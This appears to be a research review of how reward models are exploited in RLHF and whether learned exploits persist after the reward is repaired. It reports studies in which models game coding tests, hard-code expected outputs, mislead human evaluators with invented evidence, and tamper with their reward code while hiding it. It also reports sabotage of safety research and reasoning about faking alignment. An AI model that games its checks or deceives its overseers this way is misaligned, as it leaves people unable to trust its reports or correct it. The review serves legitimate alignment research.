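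That reward model captured only part of the game because its labels came from early play. A fresh policy can face the opposite gap if the reward model was trained on many labels of skilled play and few of clumsy play. The standard method of Christiano and colleagues could have created such a gap, because on Atari it kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, none of the 500 labels on the untrained agent's play remained.

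In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the retraining test on nine games. Their agents first imitated an expert's play and then trained for 50 million steps. After every 100,000 steps, a simulated labeler compared new clips, and the researchers trained the reward model on all the labels so far, which numbered 6,800 by the end. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

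The new agents had a fully trained reward model from their first step, but they did not score significantly higher than agents trained in the usual way in any game. They scored much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where usual training reached about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. With the frozen reward model, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell, so the new agents had found exploits.

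How well a reward model fitted its labels didn't predict whether new agents trained on it would fail. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's error was close to the minimum possible given the number of ties among the labels, yet the new agents failed. The fit was worst in Enduro, a racing game, where the error was more than four times the minimum, but the new agents didn't fail. The poor fit came mostly from pairs of nearly identical clips, which matter little for learning to drive.

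Ibarz and colleagues show the exploits only in videos, but they suggest that one cause is reward models that time rewards imprecisely. Each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, and the reward model has to divide the credit among them. Suppose picking up a key earns one point, and the reward model spreads that point evenly over the 25 steps spent near the key. The total for the clip is correct, but each step near the key now earns 0.04 points, so an agent that waits beside it for 1,000 steps collects 40 points without picking it up.

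New labels would expose this trick, since clips of waiting would lose to clips of picking up the key. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only when they stopped collecting labels. In their usual runs, the true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but only temporarily.

Those agents recovered while continuing from their latest weights. In Wolf and colleagues' language model simulations, badly overoptimized policies that continued from their latest weights did not recover. The difference may be partly because each agent trained for only 100,000 steps before the reward model changed. The agents also stored up to a million past steps, plus the expert's play, and rescored them with the current reward model whenever they learned from them. An agent could therefore return to better behavior without first finding it again by chance. PPO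 normally can't do this because it learns from newly sampled responses.

The Atari test has a weakness as evidence about fresh policies because the agent was new and the reward model also went uncorrected for 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to continue training the original agent against the same frozen reward model. If that agent also found exploits, the failure would be ordinary overoptimization and would be little evidence about the effect of starting over.

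### A better sampler and a worse relearner

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning fail. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward. The reward model trained on 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected in 50 batches. With the number of comparisons fixed, the researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps between batches.

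For each setting, five relearners (fresh policies) were trained on each of ten reward models. Longer training of the sampler, the policy the reward model was fitted to, produced better samplers but worse relearners. The time a relearner spends on a frozen reward model can't easily explain this trend, because the settings differed in how long the sampler was trained.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips in the comparisons was responsible. When the sampler trained for 8 million steps, it spent most of that time moving well, so most of the clips showed high-reward behavior. When it trained for 1 million, the clips covered poor, middling and good running more evenly. A reward model fitted mainly to good running may give poor guidance to a robot that can't yet run. The researchers didn't vary the mix of clips separately from the sampler's training, however.

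The effect didn't appear in a simple grid world of 100 cells, where the agent had to reach one corner. Training the sampler for longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, but relearners did no worse. A reward model can thus become less accurate overall without making new policies trained on it perform worse.

Another grid world shows how a design choice can decide the result. A wall with a narrow gap divided its 400 cells into two halves, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outside half. The researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor reinforcement learning could not have caused a failure.

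Across 20 runs with a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. With the average of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so evaluating only the samplers would not have revealed the difference. McKinney and colleagues don't give a failure rate across all their experiments.

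Averaging helped because the errors outside the covered cells were largely random. The reward model received each cell as a separate input, so a cell that appeared in no comparison got a more or less arbitrary score. A relearner is trained toward the highest score anywhere, so the largest error matters most. If 200 uncovered cells have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the largest is about 2.7s on average. Averaging five independent reward models divides this by √5, to about 1.2s, which may be too small to outweigh the real reward in the covered cells.

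Averaging reward models helps only to the extent that they make different errors. McKinney and colleagues averaged models trained on random resamples of the same comparisons. But Wolf and colleagues averaged small reward models from successive rounds, and found little benefit.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

New policies did much better in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The method adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and a simulated labeler compares its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy. The method then retrains the correction from scratch on all the comparisons so far.

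A comparison between two behaviors doesn't determine which one's score to change. Suppose the hand-written part of a reward for managing highway traffic gives 10 points for blocking an on-ramp and 6 for letting cars merge, but the labeler prefers merging. Either lowering the score for blocking or raising the score for merging would fix the ranking. The method penalizes changes to the preferred behavior's score, so it tends to lower the score for blocking. It also penalizes changes wherever the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Without these penalties, the correction tended to reward whatever the reference policy did, even when that was far from the best option.

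For each of three tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the final repaired reward, using three random seeds. They trained these policies for much longer than any policy had trained during repair.

| Task | Exploit of the hand-written reward | New policies after normal training | New policies after much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Self-driving cars block an on-ramp to keep highway traffic fast | Near-optimal | No worse |
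| Insulin for a diabetes patient | The policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Near-optimal | Worse |
| Pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns continue when few people are infected | Near-optimal | Better |

The insulin result suggests that passing the test at one training length doesn't guarantee passing at another. During repair, each policy trained for a fixed number of steps, so the comparisons covered only behavior the policy could reach in those steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps.

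Their procedure also made the test easier to pass. In these three tasks, every round restarted the policy from the reference policy's weights, so the reward had already been used to train a series of restarted policies. Every comparison also included the reference policy's behavior, so the data always covered the behavior each restart began with. The result is good evidence that the repaired reward works with new random seeds, but weaker evidence about a reward model refitted alongside a policy that never restarted.

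The reference policy appears to matter more for the coverage it adds to the comparisons than for its own quality. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the usual one. Replacing half of the comparisons with pairs drawn entirely from the current policy worsened early results in the pandemic task and a small grid world, and later results in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, however, the mixed data eventually gave the best policy.

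### What this means for restarted language models

The same gap in coverage can occur in iterated RLHF. Suppose the SFT policy often answers only half of a two-part question. Labelers penalize this in round one, and later policies answer both parts. By round four, the newest pairs contain almost no half-answers, so a reward model fitted only to those pairs has little evidence about how to score them. This rarely matters if training continues from the latest weights, because that policy rarely gives half-answers. But a policy restarted from the SFT weights gives them immediately, and if the reward model happens to score them highly because they are concise, training will reinforce them.

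Keeping the round-one pairs fills this gap because they contain the SFT policy's responses, which are the kind the restarted policy produces first. Pairs from the intermediate rounds cover some of the range between those responses and the newest ones. A KL penalty measured from the SFT policy makes the early pairs more useful by keeping the restarted policy closer to the responses they cover.

Old pairs can't cover a path that no earlier policy took, though. The Atari reward models were trained on every label, and new agents still exploited them in three of the nine games. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report another example from their baseline, ordinary preference learning, in a grid world where the agent has to water tomatoes. In each round, they fitted a new reward model to all the comparisons so far and trained a randomly initialized policy on it. Performance rose and fell from round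 to round instead of improving steadily.

After 1,800 comparisons, one policy stayed at a single tomato. The reward model had learned from many pairs that visiting more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every step spent on a tomato cell, while the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. The reward model lacked enough evidence that staying at one tomato was worth less than visiting several, even though the data included all the old comparisons. The policy had no earlier weights, so it could not have inherited the exploit.

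For language models, the closest evidence comes from experiments that weren't designed to test retraining. McKinney and colleagues described the checks on language models before 2023 as preliminary. In Wolf and colleagues' later runs with only the newest pairs, policies restarted from the SFT weights still improved greatly by round four. The round-four reward model could therefore be used to improve a policy starting from the SFT weights, even though none of the responses in its training pairs were sampled directly from the SFT policy.

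The gap may be smaller for language models than for robots. An SFT policy already writes fluent answers, many of them similar to the trained policy's, while a randomly initialized robot controller does almost nothing that resembles running.

Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy in every round of their successful runs, so those runs don't show whether a reward model refitted alongside a continuously trained policy would work for training a new policy. Testing this would require freezing such a reward model and training two policies against it for the same number of steps, one from the SFT weights and one from the latest policy weights. If the gold reward fell only for the policy that started from the SFT weights, the reward model would probably be missing evidence about early responses. If it fell for both, overoptimization of a fixed reward model would be the simpler explanation.

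## Errors that successive reward models share

Restarting from the SFT policy removes an exploit from the policy's weights, but the policy can learn it again if the new reward model overrates the same responses as the old one. A brief search found no study that tests this directly, by having a later round's reward model score the responses that exploited an earlier one. Related experiments suggest that reward models trained on the same preferences share some of their errors. Retraining the reward model on responses that exploited an earlier one weakens old exploits but doesn't always eliminate them, and it can't correct a mistake that labelers keep making.

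### Where shared errors come from

| What the two reward models have in common | How it produces the same error | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Both start with the same internal representation of text, so they generalize alike | A base model with different pretraining |
| Retained preference pairs | Both learn the same misleading associations | New pairs that contradict the old ones |
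| Labelers | People make the same mistake in every round | More time, better tools or different labelers |
| Missing kinds of response | No pair shows what an unusual response is worth | Pairs that include such responses |

Random labeling mistakes carry over less easily, because a second batch of labels has its own random mistakes. The old mistakes affect the new reward model only through labeled pairs kept from the first batch.

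### A worked example

Define a reward model's error on a response as its score minus the response's true quality. Suppose that the errors of two successive reward models are jointly normal with mean zero, equal spread and a correlation of 0.7. If the first model overrates a group of responses by 2 standard deviations, the second overrates them on average by

0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations

Individual errors vary around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71, so the second model overrates 97.5% of these responses.

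This assumes that the second model has no labels on these responses, but iterated RLHF supplies them. How much they help depends on where the shared error came from. Suppose labelers' consistent mistakes account for 0.3 of the correlation, and the common base model and retained data account for the other 0.4. Then 0.6 of the expected overrating of 1.4 comes from the labelers and 0.8 from the other sources. Enough new comparisons between exploiting and plain responses could remove the 0.8, but the 0.6 would remain because the new labels would contain the same mistakes.

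A low correlation makes it less likely that an old exploit returns but says little about new ones.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models agree when trained on the same preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

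The differences appeared when the researchers optimized against one of these models. They used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored those picks with the other models.

| Reward model scoring the chosen summaries | Average score without selection | Average score, best of 64 | Share of the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose them | 0.67 | 2.88 | 100% |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 89% |
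| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 76% |

The gap between 89% and 76% is better evidence of shared error than the 76% alone, because much of the gain that other models confirm may be real improvement. Models with the same pretraining as the chooser are no more accurate in general, so their extra agreement with it probably reflects errors from the pretrained model they share. The gap was similar for the smallest models, which had 220 million parameters.

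Averaging several reward models can't remove the errors they share, so optimizing the average is another way to look for those errors. The next table shows results for dialogue policies trained on 220-million-parameter reward models. A much larger T5 reward model scored the policies' answers.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
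| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining made the decline much smaller but did not prevent it. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, which penalizes responses the models disagree about, gave only 0.64 at the weakest KL penalty. This suggests that the models overrated some of the same policy responses.

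The evaluator may also share these errors, because it learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they replaced the evaluator with PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences.

They also found exploits that averaging across pretraining seeds failed to stop. Dialogue policies began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers from policies trained on the averaged reward, and from those trained on three of the five individual reward models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

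Coste and colleagues had more success with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimization when they took the lowest of the five scores or penalized disagreement among them. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, these methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance.

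Distance from the SFT policy may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, though they also used different tasks and labels. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers corresponds to only 8.4 nats of KL divergence, while some PPO runs exceeded 150 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members give usefully different scores to responses near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

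### From ensembles to successive rounds

Ensemble members train on the same labels, and none trains on labels for the responses that exploit the others. A reward model refitted in round two does train on such labels, so it should share fewer errors with its predecessor than two ensemble members share with each other. But developers often reuse the same pretrained model in every round, which makes successive reward models more alike than the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' most varied ensembles. Their models with the same pretraining are therefore the better comparison, and they show roughly how many errors successive reward models would share without the new labels.

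Reward models from different developers have less in common, and their weaknesses differ more. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and a version altered to exploit reward models. On average, individual models preferred the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs, but some did worse than chance on particular alterations. When the altered response left out expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good response 21% of the time and another 40%. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of alteration. The test used fixed pairs, so it doesn't show which exploits a policy would find through training.

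In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find exploits in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another didn't penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on the first transferred weakly to other models, and attacks didn't transfer between the other two.

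This probably understates how many exploits reward models share. The attacking policy was rewarded for a high score from the target model and a low score from a second one, with the second score weighted 8 to 12 times as heavily. An exploit that scored high on both models would therefore have earned very little reward.

### Length bias

A bias toward longer responses is the best-documented example of an error that could recur from round to round. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this bias from preference labels through reward models to trained policies, using three datasets and one 7-billion-parameter Llama base model.

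| Source of preferences | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human labels | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, user votes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, automatically generated | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column gives the share of the reward gain that remains when comparing only answers of similar length. For WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers, even though labelers preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most training pairs and rose mostly on pairs where length predicted the label. Many of its high-confidence errors also came from relying on length.

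Balancing the labels doesn't reliably remove a reward model's bias toward longer answers. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.1 for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but only to 0.62 for RLCD. For WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better for Stack Exchange, where it led to shorter answers that won 57% of simulated comparisons against those from ordinary PPO. New labels with no overall preference for length can therefore still produce a length-biased reward model.

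Longer answers can also be more informative, so not all of the preference for length is error. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the WebGPT reward model with a reward for approaching a target length, the resulting policy beat the SFT policy in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The simulated judge may also have been biased toward longer answers, which would make this exploit hard to detect with the same judge in later rounds.

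Singhal and colleagues studied a single round, so their results don't show whether answers keep getting longer over further rounds. That would depend on whether labelers still favor the longer of two answers when both are already long.

### Retraining on responses that exploit the old model

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacks to repair reward models. They paired about 1,000 attacking responses with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary responses as better without human labeling, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus these pairs. They then searched for attacks on the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

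Each search targeted the newly trained reward model, so this is better evidence than a test on the old attacks alone. Policies trained on the repaired models also improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, although in the simulated setting their best quality rose only slightly. But the search depended on a second model giving the response a low score, so it can miss responses that all the reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can correct errors that reward models don't share, but it doesn't show what happens to shared errors.

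Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, come closer to testing whether an exploit returns. They trained a "hacker" policy to exploit a reward model while evading a detector. For one baseline, they retrained the reward model on the hacker's responses and ran RLHF again. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behavior | SFT policy | PPO, original reward model | PPO with KL penalty, original reward model | RLHF, retrained reward model |
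|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming includes writing the expected outputs directly into a program. Retraining the reward model eliminated about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and response length seen with ordinary PPO, but less than half of the increase in gaming. The same pattern appeared in two other language models.

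The extra length that remained may reflect a shared error that retraining didn't correct, though some of that length may have improved the answers. Beigi and colleagues also used responses from a policy built to find exploits. In ordinary iterated RLHF, the new pairs come from a policy trained only to raise its score, so they may contain fewer clear examples of any one exploit. A direct test would compare the scores that the old, retrained and gold reward models give to responses that exploited the old one. Adding a reward model refitted without the new labels would show how much those labels helped.

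### When people prefer the exploit

All these repairs require labels that mark the exploit as worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can itself make such labels harder to get. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

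| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points in three comparisons, while correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering policies defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and arguing more consistently. Incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

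Collecting more labels of this kind could make the problem worse. Suppose five evaluators judge each wrong answer and the majority decides. If each evaluator independently has a 46.7% chance of approving a wrong answer, the majority approves 44% of wrong answers. If the chance is 70.2%, the majority approves 84%. A reward model refitted on these judgments would be trained on strong evidence in favor of the exploit.

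Wen and colleagues ran only one round and didn't refit a reward model on the new judgments, so this last step is an inference. Evaluators also judged one output at a time, and they might have noticed the error if they had seen a correct answer beside the wrong one. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

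## Exploits that remain in a language model after its reward is changed

A retrained reward model may stop overrating an exploit while the policy keeps producing it. To see how often this happens, researchers train a language model until it exploits one reward, then train it on a corrected or different reward and check how much of the exploit remains. The exploit can become rare on tasks where it is no longer rewarded, yet survive on other tasks and return within a few dozen training steps once it is rewarded again. Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks graded by fixed test programs, and in several experiments the researchers taught the exploit deliberately.

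### What to measure

After the reward is changed, researchers can measure how often the model still uses the same exploit on the original kind of task and how often it shows related behavior on new tasks. For example, a model that learned to fool a test program might also start telling users what they want to hear.

In programming experiments, a "hack" is usually an answer that passes the current grader but fails a stricter hidden check. Once developers repair the grader, the same answer fails both, so the measured hack rate drops to zero even if the policy hasn't changed. To test fairly whether the exploit remains, developers can score the new policy's answers with the old grader or count the behavior directly. If the policy had learned to pad its answers with closing summaries, they would count those summaries, whatever reward they now earn.

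### Switching to a correct reward

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) advises developers to look for flaws in a reward before training, because a policy that finds a flaw "encodes it in weights" and nobody can fix it afterwards. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested what happens when the reward changes partway through training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that three kinds of trick could fool. After about 180 steps, 40% of its programs used these tricks. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy on a different reward.

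With complete tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests. The hack rate under these tests started at 3%, so the policy had mostly stopped using the tricks, but the rate rose back to 25% in 22 steps.

Beigi and colleagues compare those 22 steps with the 164 that the original policy needed to reach 25%, and call this a 7.5-fold acceleration. But hacking in the first run rose mainly over its final 60 steps. If that run lasted 200 steps, as the checkpoints suggest, the rise began around step 140 and the rate reached 25% about 24 steps later. The second rise was therefore about as fast as the first, and the model reached 25% sooner because it did not have to find the tricks again.

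The 3% of programs that were still hacks may explain the head start, since training can reinforce only what the policy produces. But the starting rate of hacking doesn't reliably predict how soon hacking will dominate. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach that point. The choice of tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled also affect the timing.

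The researchers also showed the model a fixed set of example hacks and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model showed a strong grasp of all three points on 74% of the examples before the switch to the complete tests. That share stayed near 73% afterward, even though the model had stopped using the hacks.

When a repair blocked only some kinds of trick, the model mostly switched to the kind that still worked. Three other copies trained on tests that blocked two of the three kinds. After 60 steps, the remaining kind appeared in 49 to 61% of programs, depending on the copy, and accounted for 85 to 91% of all hacks.

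Exploits can also disappear and later return without any change to the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models began trying to rewrite their tests at the first training step, stopped when this earned no reward, and later found a version that worked. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated 100 iterations of closing loopholes. Later outputs often used the same mechanism as before but appeared to follow the wording of the patches more closely.

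### Continuing from a hacked policy or starting again

The closest comparison between continued and fresh policies comes from Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 programming tasks whose graders had eight kinds of flaw. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 that exploited the graders. During training, a second language model wrote a patch whenever a policy exploited a grader. The patch took effect only if it blocked the exploit and the grader still accepted valid solutions.

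The table shows results after training, on held-out tasks whose graders the researchers did not fix. For the last row, training continued from a checkpoint that was already hacking on most tasks.

| Training | Hacks, held-out tasks | Hacks, tasks with new kinds of flaw | Correct answers, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| No repairs, 160 steps | 83.0% | 26.2% | 9.5% |
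| 192 graders repaired before training, 160 steps | 0.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Repairs throughout training, 160 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Repairs begun from a hacked checkpoint, 80 steps | 85.7% | 24.2% | 10.3% |

In the run from the hacked checkpoint, hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. Two steps give the policy very little time to change, so the patched graders probably rejected the exploits and the answers no longer counted as hacks. On the held-out tasks, the policy still hacked about as often as it would have without the repairs. The run that supplied the checkpoint had no repairs and ended at 86.9%.

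Two features of the training could explain why the corrected reward had so little effect. Each update compares 16 answers to the same task, so if all of them fail and get the same reward, the update doesn't push the policy away from the exploit. The prompt also reflects the current version of the task, so a policy could learn to solve tasks where the flaw is gone and keep exploiting it where it is still visible. Lu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

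Starting with a fresh policy looks far better, but the continued policy trained on repaired graders for half as many steps, and each configuration ran with only one random seed. The row with 192 repaired graders comes closest to restarting on a corrected reward. A restart gives little protection if most of the reward's flaws remain. With only nine graders repaired in advance, a fresh policy ended up hacking on 84.7% of held-out answers.

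The timing of repairs also mattered. Delaying every patch by 50 steps still left hacking at 0.2% on held-out tasks, because the patches arrived before hacking took off at around step 72. This supports refitting the reward model in iterated RLHF before an exploit dominates the policy's answers. Timing may also help explain why Beigi and colleagues' model recovered so quickly under complete tests. Its hack rate was 40% when the reward changed, so it still produced many other answers that training could reinforce.

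*Countdown-Code* (2026) varied the starting weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) included examples of reward hacking, the model also hacked during reinforcement learning. Filtering out those examples kept hacking near zero throughout the run. Leaving them in and penalizing detected hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. On two other programming benchmarks, increasing the penalty cut hacking from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Restarting from the SFT policy therefore avoids an exploit only if the fine-tuning data didn't already teach it.

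### From test programs to preference reward models

Repairing a test program usually corrects an exploit much more strongly than refitting a reward model does. The repaired program gives a hack little or no reward, while a refitted reward model may score a padded answer only slightly below a plain one, or the same. Iterated RLHF would therefore remove an exploit more slowly than the programming results suggest.

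In another way, those results may be too pessimistic. A prompt in iterated RLHF looks the same before and after developers refit the reward model, so the policy can't learn to use an exploit only where the old flaw is visible. If the prompts stay similar between rounds, developers also train the policy directly with the new reward in the situations where the exploit occurs.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) changed a preference-based reward while training a policy with 35 billion total parameters to reply as a clinical counselor. Every five steps, another language model listed any undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and a judge then subtracted 0.5 points for each listed habit in a reply.

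Rare habits vanished within a few steps. The most common ones became much less frequent but remained at low rates until the end. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew similarly until a penalty covered it. The remaining cases aren't clear evidence that habits persist after they stop being rewarded, because the underlying reward model hadn't changed. If that model gave a habit more than 0.5 extra points in some replies, the habit still increased the total reward for those replies.

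The researchers also retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones aimed at these habits. Training the policy against the new model again raised scores on an outside benchmark and then lowered them, while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different this time. This is good evidence that new exploits can replace old ones when a preference reward model is retrained, although people didn't label the new pairs. The preferred replies had to rank in the top quarter by the old model's score, so the new data may have passed on other errors from that model.

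*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrects a policy that has already finished RLHF. The method estimates the reward that the policy seems to have learned and splits it into a legitimate part, R_clean, and an exploitable part, R_hack. One version then trains the policy on R_clean alone, with a KL penalty measured from the exploiting policy. Another also subtracts η · R_hack. The optimal policy under the first version keeps the exploit's old advantage, as it does when the KL reference moves between rounds. The second version can cancel that advantage (with η = 1, if both training stages use the same KL coefficient). Beigi and colleagues report that their repairs reduced hacking and kept capabilities within 3% of the original model's. Even training on R_clean alone could reduce hacking, since R_clean may be higher for answers without the exploit.

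### Related behavior on new tasks

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, is an early experiment on how gaming spreads to new tasks. They trained a model on a sequence of environments that rewarded gaming. The early environments rewarded agreeing with a user's political views and flattering users, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the model in an environment it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

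The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that hadn't been trained on the early, gameable environments never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to game the early environments reduced tampering in the later ones but didn't eliminate it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, used programming environments from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about possible exploits, then trained it in environments where they worked. As the model learned to hack, it also began to behave badly in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Half of its responses to questions about its goals contained reasoning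 about pretending to be aligned.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests afterward but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it uses tools and works through several steps. Using more varied RLHF prompts was effective against this misbehavior. The misbehavior that remained after standard RLHF was concentrated in situations its prompts hadn't covered, much as Lu and colleagues' policy kept hacking where the graders were still flawed.

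Anthropic's RLHF shows that later training with a preference-based reward can stop a model from behaving badly on the tests developers are most likely to run, while leaving the bad behavior elsewhere. It differs from a second round of iterated RLHF because it used a different reward on different tasks and did not fix the programming reward.

Exploits and corrections can spread unevenly between tasks. Beigi and colleagues found in reward-auditing experiments that training a policy to game code raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, while training for sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Their defense against sycophancy also cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The defense operated during training, so these results don't show whether a correction would spread equally well after a policy had learned the exploit.

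### A habit or a disposition to seek reward

An exploit that remains after the reward is changed could be a habit, where the model gives a certain kind of answer in certain situations because earlier training reinforced it. It could also come from a general tendency to seek reward, in which case the model would look for ways to raise its score even on tasks where it had never learned an exploit.

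These explanations predict different behavior after the reward changes. A model with a strong habit may keep padding its answers when padding is no longer rewarded, while a model that seeks reward should stop once it can detect the change, and then look for something else that is rewarded. An exploit that persists after it stops being rewarded is therefore better evidence of a habit than of reward seeking.

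*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) supports the habit explanation in a setting where the task changed instead of the reward. When the researchers replaced a task with a new one, agents were more likely after reinforcement learning to keep taking actions suited to the old one. This happened in all three test environments, and training on contrasting tasks reduced it.

A model can also learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 demonstrations of hacking, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. Its hacking score on new tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100, but only 0.8 to 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.45% for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the hacking demonstrations before training left the hacking score unchanged, so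 the model didn't need all 605 to learn the habit.

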